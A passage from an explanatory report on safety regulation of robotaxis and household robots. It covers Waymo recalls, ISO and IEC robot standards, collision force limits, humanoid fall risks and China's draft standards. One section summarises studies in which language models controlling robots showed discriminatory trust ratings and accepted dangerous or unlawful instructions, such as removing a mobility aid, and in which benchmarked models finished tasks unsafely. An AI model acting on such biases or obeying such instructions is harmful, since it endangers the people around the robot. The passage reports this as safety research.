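The update may still have helped. The period after it is much longer and Waymo's fleet was growing, so the cars may have made the mistake less often per bus even though the total rose. Waymo told St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, that it had received no school bus citations since March. The company is also confident that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that January morning. But the benchmark in the UN rules is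 a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

### Seven cars between the cones

Waymo's next fleet-wide problem was on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could "enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones" because the software didn't recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

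A drunk or lost human driver may also end up among the cones, but a road crew would be very unlikely to meet seven of them in one day. The seven Waymos ended up there because they all had the same defect.

Roadworks also complicate the operational design domain, because a lane may be inside it in the afternoon and outside it at night, once a crew puts out cones. The car may not notice the change if its perception has failed, but it could use separate information, such as the highway authority's schedule of closures. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned roadworks, software changes and more help from remote staff.

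Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Between 1 October and 9 November, it had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, according to Rivers. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

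Waymo filed two more recalls. One was for the closed-lane incidents, in which the company reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November, it still had no permanent fix for that problem. The other was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall.

### In the way of an ambulance

The difficulty with police hand signals was part of a wider problem. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found at least six emergencies, including a mass shooting,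 in which responders had to move a Waymo themselves.

NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". This position is strict because it treats a car that can't deal with a fire engine as defective in its design. But NHTSA specified no penalties in its letter. It asked companies to prioritize the problem and attend meetings by the end of the month.

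Stopping may be the worst thing to do in these cases. A robotaxi that halts in a narrow street may keep its passengers safe while endangering someone waiting for the fire engine behind it. Crash statistics don't measure this harm. If a patient died because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, the death wouldn't appear in Waymo's injury figures, because the car hadn't crashed.

### Recalling software

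Recalls are designed for defective parts. When a carmaker recalls a model for a weak bolt, perhaps a few per cent of the cars have the bad bolt, and some owners never bring theirs in. In both the school bus and the June freeway recalls, Waymo reported that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect. But it owns all of them, and had already updated every one before filing the school bus recall. The recall form also has a space for the federal safety standard the vehicle fails to meet. Waymo left it blank both times because no such standard covers driving software.

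The same updates can also spread a defect, as the August 2025 release did. Companies can limit the damage by sending each release to a few cars first, but those cars may not meet enough school buses to reveal an occasional mistake.

Software fixes are also harder to verify. An engineer can test a new bolt until it breaks, but a correction to a car's driving software may work only in the situations the engineers had in mind. If cars wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 500 before an update, then by the rule of three a company would need about 1,500 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that the new version does better, and about 15,000 to show that it does ten times better. A large fleet could reach these totals fairly quickly, but only by testing the fix near children. Staged tests and replays of recorded encounters are safer, but they need to include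 the conditions that caused the original mistake.

### Was the public the test?

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo calls its November recalls a standard part of its approach to safety. There is a good argument for this view. The company found the cause of the school bus problem within weeks and took its cars off freeways when they kept entering roadworks. It reported no collisions from either problem, and its overall injury record is far better than that of human drivers. It can also correct its cars' driving with a software update, whereas no carmaker can correct the habits of 3,000 human drivers in a fortnight.

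Critics can point out that schoolchildren and road crews were exposed to these mistakes without having agreed to be part of a test. Stopped school buses and closed lanes are everyday situations, so developers could have tested for them thoroughly before release. In both cases, more incidents followed the first repair. The safety engineer Philip Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall didn't fully solve the problem. The lack of collisions may also have been partly luck, since a car that passes a stopped bus hits a child only if one is in the way.

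Regulators also depended heavily on what the companies told them. The NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct the Tempe crash almost to the tenth of a second, but Cruise filed a false report that hid the most important fact about its crash. Outsiders noticed some of the Waymo incidents because school buses in Austin carry cameras and a passing driver filmed the car at the police roadblock. If a car made a similar mistake on an empty street at night, the company might be the only one to know.

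Recalls and permit restrictions have contained known problems well, as the favourable view holds, because a company can take thousands of cars off the freeway almost at once. They have been much worse at establishing that a repair works before the cars return, which supports the critics. In June, Waymo itself decided whether its cars were ready to return. Since the November ban, it has needed California's agreement to return to the state's freeways, which is closer to the UN rules on restarting a driving system. Before agreeing, the state could require the cars to get through a set number of staged closures, at night and with different cone layouts, without entering a closed lane.

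## How are household robots tested and certified?

A driverless car can kill someone at ordinary driving speeds, so its safety depends mainly on avoiding collisions. Most household robots are light and slow, so their makers can accept some collisions as long as they are harmless. A 4-kilogram robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about as much energy as a tennis ball dropped from 30 centimetres. Stronger robots need more safeguards, and standards committees are still working out how hard a robot may bump into people in the home. Sales of consumer service robots rose 37 per cent in 2025, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an industry press release published by LiveNews.co.nz.

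### Vacuums and lawnmowers

Robot vacuums and lawnmowers come under IEC 60335, the family of safety standards that also covers kettles and toasters. Part 1 contains the general requirements. Laboratories check for electric shock, overheating and fire, and they deliberately create faults, such as jamming a motor to see whether it gets dangerously hot. Part 2-2 adds requirements for vacuum cleaners, and Part 2-107 adds requirements for robot lawnmowers.

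The mower is the more dangerous of the two because it has a spinning blade and often works unattended. Part 2-107 covers blade guards, thrown stones, and the sensors that must stop the blade when someone lifts or tips the mower. Its tests are easy to repeat, since a laboratory can lift the mower and time how long the blade takes to stop, but they don't require the mower to distinguish a child from a tree.

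IEC 62849 standardises tests of how well mobile household robots do things like finding their way around, so that buyers can compare products. It has no safety requirements or pass marks, so a robot could do very well in its tests and still be unsafe.

### Robots that fetch, lift and carry

Robots that interact more closely with people are covered by ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, whose current edition dates from 2014. A personal care robot is one that directly improves someone's quality of life and isn't a medical device. The standard focuses on three types of these robots.

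| Type | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile servant robot | Travels around, handles objects or gives information | A robot that brings a cup of tea |
| Physical assistant robot | Supports or strengthens the user's movements | An exoskeleton for a healthy person |
| Person carrier robot | Takes people to a destination | A self-balancing personal transporter |

It excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices, military and police robots, anything that flies or travels on water, and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour.

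A robot's category depends on its purpose. For example, in guidance on the standard, ISO (2019) classifies an exoskeleton as a medical robot if it compensates for the wearer's disability, but as a physical assistant robot if it helps a medical worker lift a patient. A robot that serves meals and also dispenses a patient's medication belongs to two categories, and its maker should consider both sets of standards. Vacuums and mowers are in a separate household category because they do housework and don't serve people through direct interaction.

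The maker of the tea-carrying robot must first list the hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot, users with very different knowledge and physical abilities, and people or pets that jump out in front of it. The maker then applies the usual remedies in order. The first is safe design, such as a light, slow arm with no sharp edges. The second is protective measures. For example, the robot might slow down or change course when it detects someone in an outer zone, and stop if they enter an inner one. Last, the maker uses the handbook to warn users about any remaining risk, but these warnings won't reach visitors and toddlers, who won't have read it.

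The maker can show that the robot meets a requirement through practical tests, measurements, or an examination of the circuit diagrams or software. The 2014 edition provides no agreed limits on pain or injury from collisions, because no complete, internationally recognised data existed. Makers who take values from elsewhere must show that those values suit their robot.

### A revision still waiting for approval

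ISO is replacing the 2014 edition. Its catalogue lists the new text as a final draft in the approval phase, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a trade magazine's guide, reported on 21 September 2026 that the new edition was still unpublished. The 2014 edition therefore remained current that autumn.

The new edition will cover service robots in general, including those that businesses use. ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) drops the requirements for person carriers, expands those for wearable robots, and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. It also excludes vacuums and mowers that the appliance standard IEC 60335 already covers.

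The 2014 edition covers the safety of pets and property where appropriate, while the draft limits its scope "primarily to human safety". This makes the standard more focused, but most buyers would probably reject a robot that runs over a sleeping cat.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a separate project numbered 25874, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. It was only a working draft in April 2026. The main difficulty with combining the two, noted in its scope statement, is that workplaces can keep the public out, while service robots may meet people of any age or ability.

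### How reliable does the stop button have to be?

Suppose the tea-carrying robot has an emergency stop button and a speed limiter that slows it near people. Engineers call these safety functions, and they fail dangerously if they don't work when someone needs them. ISO 13482 uses the approach of ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls that grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Car engineers grade functions in much the same way with automotive integrity levels.

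| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 hours |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 100,000 hours |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 1 million hours |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 10 million hours |

Under the draft revision, the required level depends on the severity of the possible injury, the probability of a dangerous situation, and the chance that the person could avoid harm. A speed limiter on a robot that carries hot drinks would need a higher level than one on a robot that carries socks.

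Even the higher levels allow a noticeable number of failures in a large fleet. If a million robots each ran for an hour a day, a speed limiter at the bottom of level d would fail dangerously about 365 times a year. Most of these failures wouldn't hurt anyone, because an injury would also require the robot to go too fast with someone in its way before the fault was found. Makers can reach the higher levels by using two independent circuits that check each other, so that a single broken wire stops the robot instead of disabling its stop button.

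However, stopping isn't always safe. If an exoskeleton loses power while its wearer is climbing stairs, the wearer may fall, so the draft treats loss of power in wearable robots as a separate hazard. An emergency stop also works only if someone can reach it. As with cars, the failure rates in the table cover only broken parts, so they leave out cases where a working sensor fails to detect a person.

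### How hard can a robot bump into someone?

The most detailed limits on contact between robots and people were written for factories. They appear in ISO/TS 15066, a specification ISO published in 2016 for robot arms that work beside people without a fence. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the requirements for these arms, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) write in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the contact limits were carried over unchanged.

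*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the forces, stiffnesses and masses below. The pressure limits also come from ISO/TS 15066, which sets them for individual points on the body, so some regions have a range. Ten newtons (N) is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Pressure limit (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
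| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 10 | 40 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 25 | 40 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 | 30 | 3 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 40 | 2 |
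| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 50 | 75 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 60 | 75 |

The robot has to stay below both the force limit and the pressure limit. A push of 140 newtons on the chest is just within the force limit, but the same push through a corner of one square centimetre exceeds the pressure limit for the breastbone. This is why robots that touch people have rounded edges and padding.

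The figures in the table are for sustained contact, such as when a robot presses someone against a wall. For impacts shorter than half a second, the limits are at least twice as high, except on the skull and face.

Engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit because a robot can control its speed but can't measure the force of a collision in advance. To do this, they treat the body as a spring. When the robot hits someone's chest, the flesh compresses until the chest and the robot are moving at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment, when the flesh has absorbed part of the robot's energy. The rest remains in the motion of the robot and the person, who has begun to recoil. The calculation accounts for this with the reduced mass, m, which combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

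Suppose the robot's moving parts weigh 16 kilograms and it is carrying 2 kilograms. ISO/TS 15066 estimates its effective mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, or 10 kilograms. A person's chest has an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness (k) of 25,000 newtons per metre, and a force limit (F) for brief impacts of 280 newtons.

```
Energy absorbed by the flesh:       ½ m v²
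Energy absorbed at the force limit: F² / 2k
Setting these equal gives:          v = F / √(k m)

1/m = 1/10 + 1/40, so m = 8 kg
v   = 280 / √(25,000 × 8) ≈ 0.63 metres per second
```

The robot therefore has to move its arm at less than about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half walking pace, wherever it might hit someone's chest. An impact at that speed compresses the chest by about 11 millimetres.

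The speed limit depends on whether the person can recoil. If they are leaning against a wall and can't, the full 10 kilograms counts and the limit falls to 0.56 metres per second. If the arm then keeps pressing, it must also stay within the lower limit for sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues point out that the speed calculation in ISO/TS 15066 doesn't explicitly cover a trapped person, and recommend treating that case separately. Homes have many places where a person could be trapped, such as sofas, beds and narrow corridors.

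The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which it was often too cautious, but in some arm positions it missed effects that could hurt someone. More accurate calculations need a good model of the robot and its load, which is hard to build if the robot might pick up a sock or a full saucepan.

Under the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, a specific application can be considered safe for collaboration, but a robot by itself no longer can. An arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when holding a screwdriver. A factory can assess each tool and task before work starts, but a household robot's owner may give it a new object every day.

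### Limits measured on healthy adults

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The force limits have weaker support because they are estimates from earlier literature. ISO intended to replace these estimates when better data became available, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

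To provide that data, Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers, covering 28 points on the body. They used a hand-cranked device to imitate pinching and a pendulum to imitate impacts, and increased the load until the volunteer reported slight pain. They left out the neck muscle because doctors thought a blow there could affect nearby nerves unpredictably. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some adults better than others.

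Other experiments support parts of the specification. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice that for pinching, which agrees with the specification's doubling of the limits for brief contact. But *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that people began to feel pain below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, although they reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that maximum had even minor bruises. The study also notes that ISO/TS 15066 sets its limits at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. Three-quarters of people would therefore feel some pain at the limit, so it is better understood as protection against injury than against pain.

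None of this shows what is safe for a child or a frail person, and the formula can give the wrong answer for them. If engineers replace the adult chest's 40 kilograms with 8 for a toddler but keep the adult force limit, the permitted speed rises from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second, because a lighter body recoils more easily. The toddler's bones and organs may tolerate much less force, but the table has no force limit for children.

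Height also matters, because an arm that would hit an adult's thigh could hit a toddler's face. For the same 10-kilogram robot, the speed limit is 0.66 metres per second for an adult's thigh but 0.14 for a face, even using the adult figures. A maker who doesn't know who will be at home would have to use the lower speed, which might make the robot too slow to be worth buying. Frail people could also fall, since a push that causes no pain could still knock them over.

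In 2014, ISO expected to include better numbers for children, elderly people and pregnant women in a future edition of ISO 13482. Ten years later, the draft revision still warns that the figures in some of the standards it relies on may not suit children and elderly people.

### Who issues the certificates?

Manufacturers usually pay a private company such as TÜV Rheinland or UL to test their robots. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) describes certificates awarded at a Berlin trade fair for products that included household robots and a humanoid. Some certificates covered mechanical or functional safety, while others covered cybersecurity or product performance. Buyers therefore can't tell much from the word "certified" on a box unless they know which standard the laboratory used.

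Following these standards is generally voluntary. In the United States, household robots don't need government approval before sale, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if one proves dangerous. In the European Union, manufacturers must meet legal safety requirements, and following standards is the easiest way to show that they have. If a product follows a harmonised standard, meaning one cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

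The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027. It covers robot lawnmowers and probably many larger service robots, but not household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, such as a vacuum with Wi-Fi. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the European version of the draft revision of ISO 13482, is meant to support the Regulation. If the EU hasn't cited the new edition by January 2027, makers will need other ways to show their robots comply.

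For most machines, the manufacturer can self-certify and attach the CE mark. But the Regulation requires a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if the manufacturer followed a harmonised standard.

A tidying robot might use a learned model to recognise toys and a simple bumper switch to stop when it touches someone. Its maker could probably assess it without a notified body, because the learned model doesn't perform a safety function. If the maker replaced the bumper with a model that detects people and keeps learning, a notified body would have to take part in the assessment. The requirement is less clear for a model that learns only at the factory, because it uses machine learning but arguably doesn't evolve. A narrow reading that excludes such models would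 leave many learned safety functions without an outside check.

The Regulation also requires makers to consider how a self-evolving machine's behaviour could foreseeably change after sale. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. These records would help investigators find out why a robot failed to stop. The rule about a defined task is easy to apply to a mower but harder to apply to a robot marketed as able to help with almost anything.

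### After the robot is sold

Calculating an injury rate for household robots requires knowing their hours of use. No regulator requires makers to publish these, though many connected vacuums and mowers record every session. American law requires companies to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and the EU publishes alerts about dangerous products. Such notices can identify a mower whose blade keeps spinning when someone lifts it, but they can't show whether robot mowers injure more people per hour than ordinary ones.

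They may also miss accidents in which the robot has no defect. In 2015 newspapers reported that a robot vacuum in South Korea had sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her. The vacuum was cleaning as usual, and sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so a hazard analysis should include this kind of situation.

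## Why do humanoids and robots run by learned models strain these standards?

Most robot standards assume that a robot is safe once its power is cut, but a humanoid that has to keep balancing falls over without power. The standards also focus on how hard a robot may touch people, but a robot that follows spoken instructions can hurt someone without touching them, for example by bringing the wrong medicine.

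### When the stop button knocks the robot over

An object stays upright if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A robot vacuum always meets this condition, so it stays where it is when it loses power. A two-legged robot has a much smaller base and stays up only by constantly adjusting its joints and moving its feet. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) suggests classifying robots partly by this difference. The report comes from a study group at IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards.

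The average humanoid in Prather and Keller's data is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, and nearly all models have a hard shell. If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid pole from a slight lean, it would hit the floor in just over a second, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. The fall would release about 530 joules, nearly 3,000 times the energy of a moving robot vacuum. A real humanoid would probably crumple and fall more slowly, but Prather and Keller warn that it could still trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

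Some machines make a controlled stop, in which they come to rest before the power goes off. A humanoid could crouch or sit down before its power is cut. But crouching takes a second or two, during which the robot needs a working computer, battery and motors, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. Designers of driverless cars face the same problem, because a car has to keep steering after a fault until it reaches a safe place.

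Balance then becomes a safety function, and engineers can give it a performance level like any other, but the level covers only failures caused by broken parts. A robot whose parts all work can still fall if it steps on a toy car, a common kind of hazard in homes.

Designers can avoid most of the problem by putting the robot's upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base, as some already do, but the robot then cannot climb stairs.

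### A standard for factories first

ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that balance actively. It justified the project by pointing to gaps between its existing standards. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

The new standard will apply to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national members send comments. Novanta, a company in the working group, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.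 The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This leaves room for new designs, but an outcome such as "the robot must not fall on anyone" needs an agreed test before a laboratory can check it.

ISO 25785-1 will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. In such workplaces, an employer can mark out a zone wider than the robot is tall and train everyone who enters it. Neither measure would work in a kitchen. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

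The IEEE study group also looked at homes. It calls stability the critical bottleneck and proposes that ASTM develop test methods, IEEE develop performance measures, and ISO set safety thresholds. Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots* mentions tracking the robot's centre of mass in real time as one possible measure. This could warn of a fall early enough for the robot to crouch or for people to move away.

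The study group's assessment of home assistants is harder to accept. The group rates their risks as moderate and lists the main ones as privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and trouble with clutter. It omits falling, even though it warns in the same report about toddlers trapped under a 60-kilogram machine. Falling should probably be near the top of the list for any two-legged robot in a home with small children.

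### What the makers offer

Companies are already selling humanoids for the home. 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025. NEO has a soft covering and weighs about 30 kilograms, so its fall would release less than half the energy of an average humanoid's. When Figure introduced a home robot the same month, it mentioned that the battery had passed UN 38.3, a set of tests for transporting lithium batteries. Those tests don't cover whether the robot will fall over or misunderstand its owner.

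1X said that owners could book one of its employees to control NEO remotely for chores it hadn't learned, and could put parts of the home off limits. The employee can choose what the robot does but can't balance it, because the connection is too slow for the many corrections a second that balancing requires. A remote operator might well notice that the robot has picked up the wrong bottle. But operators also make mistakes, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus in Austin, and they can see inside the home. Prather and Keller add that a networked robot could be used for surveillance and is a target for anyone who wants to take control of it.

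### Harm without force

If an elderly man asks a robot for his heart tablets, it could bring his wife's sleeping pills and still stay far below every contact limit. ISO 13482 directs makers to consider wrong decisions by the robot, but it sets no limits for them equivalent to those in the force table.

Carnegie Mellon University gives everyday examples of how the same movement can be safe or dangerous depending on the context. Pouring water into a cup is fine, but pouring it near a power socket isn't. A robot can safely tilt a closed box, but the contents may fall out if the box is open. Force sensors can't tell these cases apart.

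The models that control such robots have also picked up associations about people from their training text. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models on 16 robot tasks, such as deciding how far to stand from someone or whom to rescue first. Each task was an unfinished sentence with a fixed set of endings, and the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each ending. In one task, a factory robot had to rate its trust in a co-worker as low, medium or high. The researchers changed only the description of the person, by age, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion or disability. When a task involved choosing between two people, they averaged the results over both orders to cancel out any bias towards whoever came first.

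Models rated people described as "gypsy" or "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "european" or "able-bodied". In a separate test with free-form instructions, every model accepted some that were dangerous, violent or unlawful, including instructions to take away someone's mobility aid.

These results are from 2024, and newer models may do better. The researchers also assumed that the robot would know the person's characteristics, and they tested the models' answers without a robot attached. Still, the test is easy to repeat, and a standard could require makers to run it on every new version of their software.

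Newer experiments test models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluated 24 of these models on simulated household and tabletop tasks, checking both whether the robot completed each task and whether it did so safely. The models that succeeded most often weren't always the safest. In a small trial, a real robot arm also sometimes finished the job but did something unsafe along the way. A buyer who compares robots by how many chores they complete could therefore choose one of the more dangerous ones.

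In one case, further training with safety labels raised a model's safety rate on the benchmark from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent. This cut unsafe runs by more than a third, but about one run in eleven was still unsafe. Many of these might only be spills or knocked-over objects. The labels came from the same benchmark as the test, so the improvement may be smaller in a real kitchen.

Neither of these studies deals fully with the medicine problem, where each movement is harmless and the danger comes later. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) comes closer by separating direct harm, where an action immediately threatens a person, from indirect harm, where the robot creates a fire, electrical, water or falling hazard. Its 13,200 video clips include examples that teach a model to do nothing when an action would be dangerous. But doing nothing is sometimes the wrong response, for instance if the robot has already turned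 on the stove.

### A simple layer beneath the learned model

Some engineers propose putting a small conventional program between the learned model and the motors, much like the emergency brake that can overrule a learned driving model. The program would allow, change or block each movement the model suggests. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif argues for such a program, with fixed rules that always give the same output for the same input. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, which sells this kind of software and would benefit if standards required it.

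One common method defines a safety margin and limits how fast it can shrink. Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from people, and d is the current distance in metres.

```
Safety margin:                         h = d − 0.3
Limit on how fast the margin shrinks:  dh/dt ≥ −h
So the closing speed must satisfy:     v ≤ d − 0.3
```

At 1.3 metres the gap may close at up to 1 metre per second, and at 0.8 metres at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 0.3 metres the robot has to stop. If the learned model outputs a higher speed than the rule allows, the program substitutes the closest allowed speed. As long as the program keeps to the rule, the margin can shrink towards zero but never become negative, whatever the model outputs.

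The program can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, and it doesn't have to change each time the company retrains the model. An interview in Automation World, *More Skilled, More Ubiquitous & More Safe*, recommends a similar division between the AI that plans, the controller that times each movement, and the safety functions. Without a separate controller, the robot would have to wait for the AI before each motor command and would move jerkily.

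The guarantee depends on d being correct. If the robot finds people with a learned detector, and the detector misses a child behind the sofa, the program will let the robot drive into the child. Makers can add a simpler sensor that detects any obstacle, but then the robot will treat a curtain like a person and may be too cautious to be useful. The rule can also become impossible to follow. If a child runs at the robot, the robot can keep its distance only by backing away, and there may be a wall behind it.

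A walking humanoid may fall if it stops suddenly, so its safety program must also account for balance, which makes the program longer and harder to verify.

A program that uses only distances and speeds cannot detect the wrong pills. The maker could add a rule that the robot may hand over medicine only after scanning a barcode that matches the person's prescription, or that it may not handle medicine at all. Such rules are good for hazards that someone has thought of, but each covers only one hazard, and a robot sold as able to help with almost anything may encounter thousands.

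### Should a standard cover the relationship?

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 avoids the hardest part of the problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that a robot changes what people do, and their behaviour then changes what the robot does. For example, a robot might offer its arm to a woman getting out of a chair. She learns to lean on it, and one day she leans before the arm is in place. The arm may have stayed within its limits throughout, so testing the robot alone would reveal no fault.

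Lee says the revision acknowledges hazards of this kind but provides no binding criteria or test methods for them, and no means of enforcement. Lee also objects to treating children, visitors, pets and clutter as unusual conditions, calling them "the baseline." Someone has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal, and Lee says the committees don't systematically include older adults, who are often the intended users.

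ISO 13482 can reasonably be defended in part, because it has to cover exoskeletons as well as robots that bring tea, and no single limit on how a robot responds to people would suit both. Broad standards usually set out a method and leave the numbers to narrower ones, as the appliance standard IEC 60335 does with its separate part for robot mowers. Governments are responsible for enforcing standards.

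Lee's complaint about test methods is harder to answer. A narrower standard for home assistants could require trials with older volunteers, including some who use walking frames or have poor eyesight. If the robot handed over objects 300 times without anyone stumbling, then by the rule of three, the true rate of stumbling would be below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, at least for people like those volunteers. The trials wouldn't show how people behave after living with the robot for a year, so the maker would also have to keep monitoring.

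In June 2026 IEEE approved a project, P7027, from a working group on safety and trust in relationships between people and robots. The project covers problems such as robots that inflate people's expectations or encourage inappropriate attachment. It will produce a recommended practice, so companies will not have to follow it.

None of these committees has much research to draw on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies from 2021 to 2025. Most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity and software robustness, standards, or ethical and social effects. A count of papers is a crude measure, but it suggests that committees will find more evidence on falls than on misunderstood instructions or emotional dependence.

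### China's numbers

China has moved faster than ISO, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, perception, decision and planning, motion control, manipulation, and a simulation platform for testing. The financial news site Jinrongjie reports in *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026) that the standards on motion control and manipulation are voluntary.

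The newspaper Beijing Daily gives some of the figures in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

| What the standards cover | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Recommended top speed near people | 0.5 metres per second |
| Updates on the robot's own posture | At least 200 a second |
| Picking up rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Picking up soft or fragile objects with one arm | At least 85% success |
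| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy |

E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, describes such figures as minimum requirements. The figures let buyers compare robots, which ISO 13482 doesn't do. But a robot could meet the target for fragile objects and still fail to pick up three glasses out of twenty.

The speed limit of 0.5 metres per second is also less cautious than it seems, because it isn't a safe speed for a collision. For a walking 66-kilogram humanoid, with half its weight used as the effective mass, the ISO/TS 15066 calculation gives a limit of about 0.42 metres per second for hitting an adult's chest. Padding would help, and so would slowing down before contact.

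On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed nine further standards, all mandatory. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists electrical safety, mechanical safety, data recording and ethics among their subjects. Under the ethics standard, a robot would have to indicate continuously, while switched on, that it is a robot. It would also have to get the user's agreement before intimate physical contact. It couldn't encourage emotional dependence, and it would need a single control to turn off its emotional mode. Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identity code so that investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident.

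These are plans to write standards, and the public had only from 3 to 9 December to comment. The proposal responds to part of Lee's criticism, since it would regulate how a robot treats people as well as how hard it hits them. An inspector could easily check for an off switch, but it would be much harder to check whether a robot encourages dependence, because a lonely person may become attached to a robot that is merely polite.

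None of the nine subjects specifically covers whether a robot chooses the right action. The closest requirement is the 95 per cent accuracy figure in the standard on decision and planning. If a robot fetched medicine twice a day and misread the request or the label 5 per cent of the time, it would make about three mistakes a month.

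## Which safety-engineering methods still work when the AI has no body?

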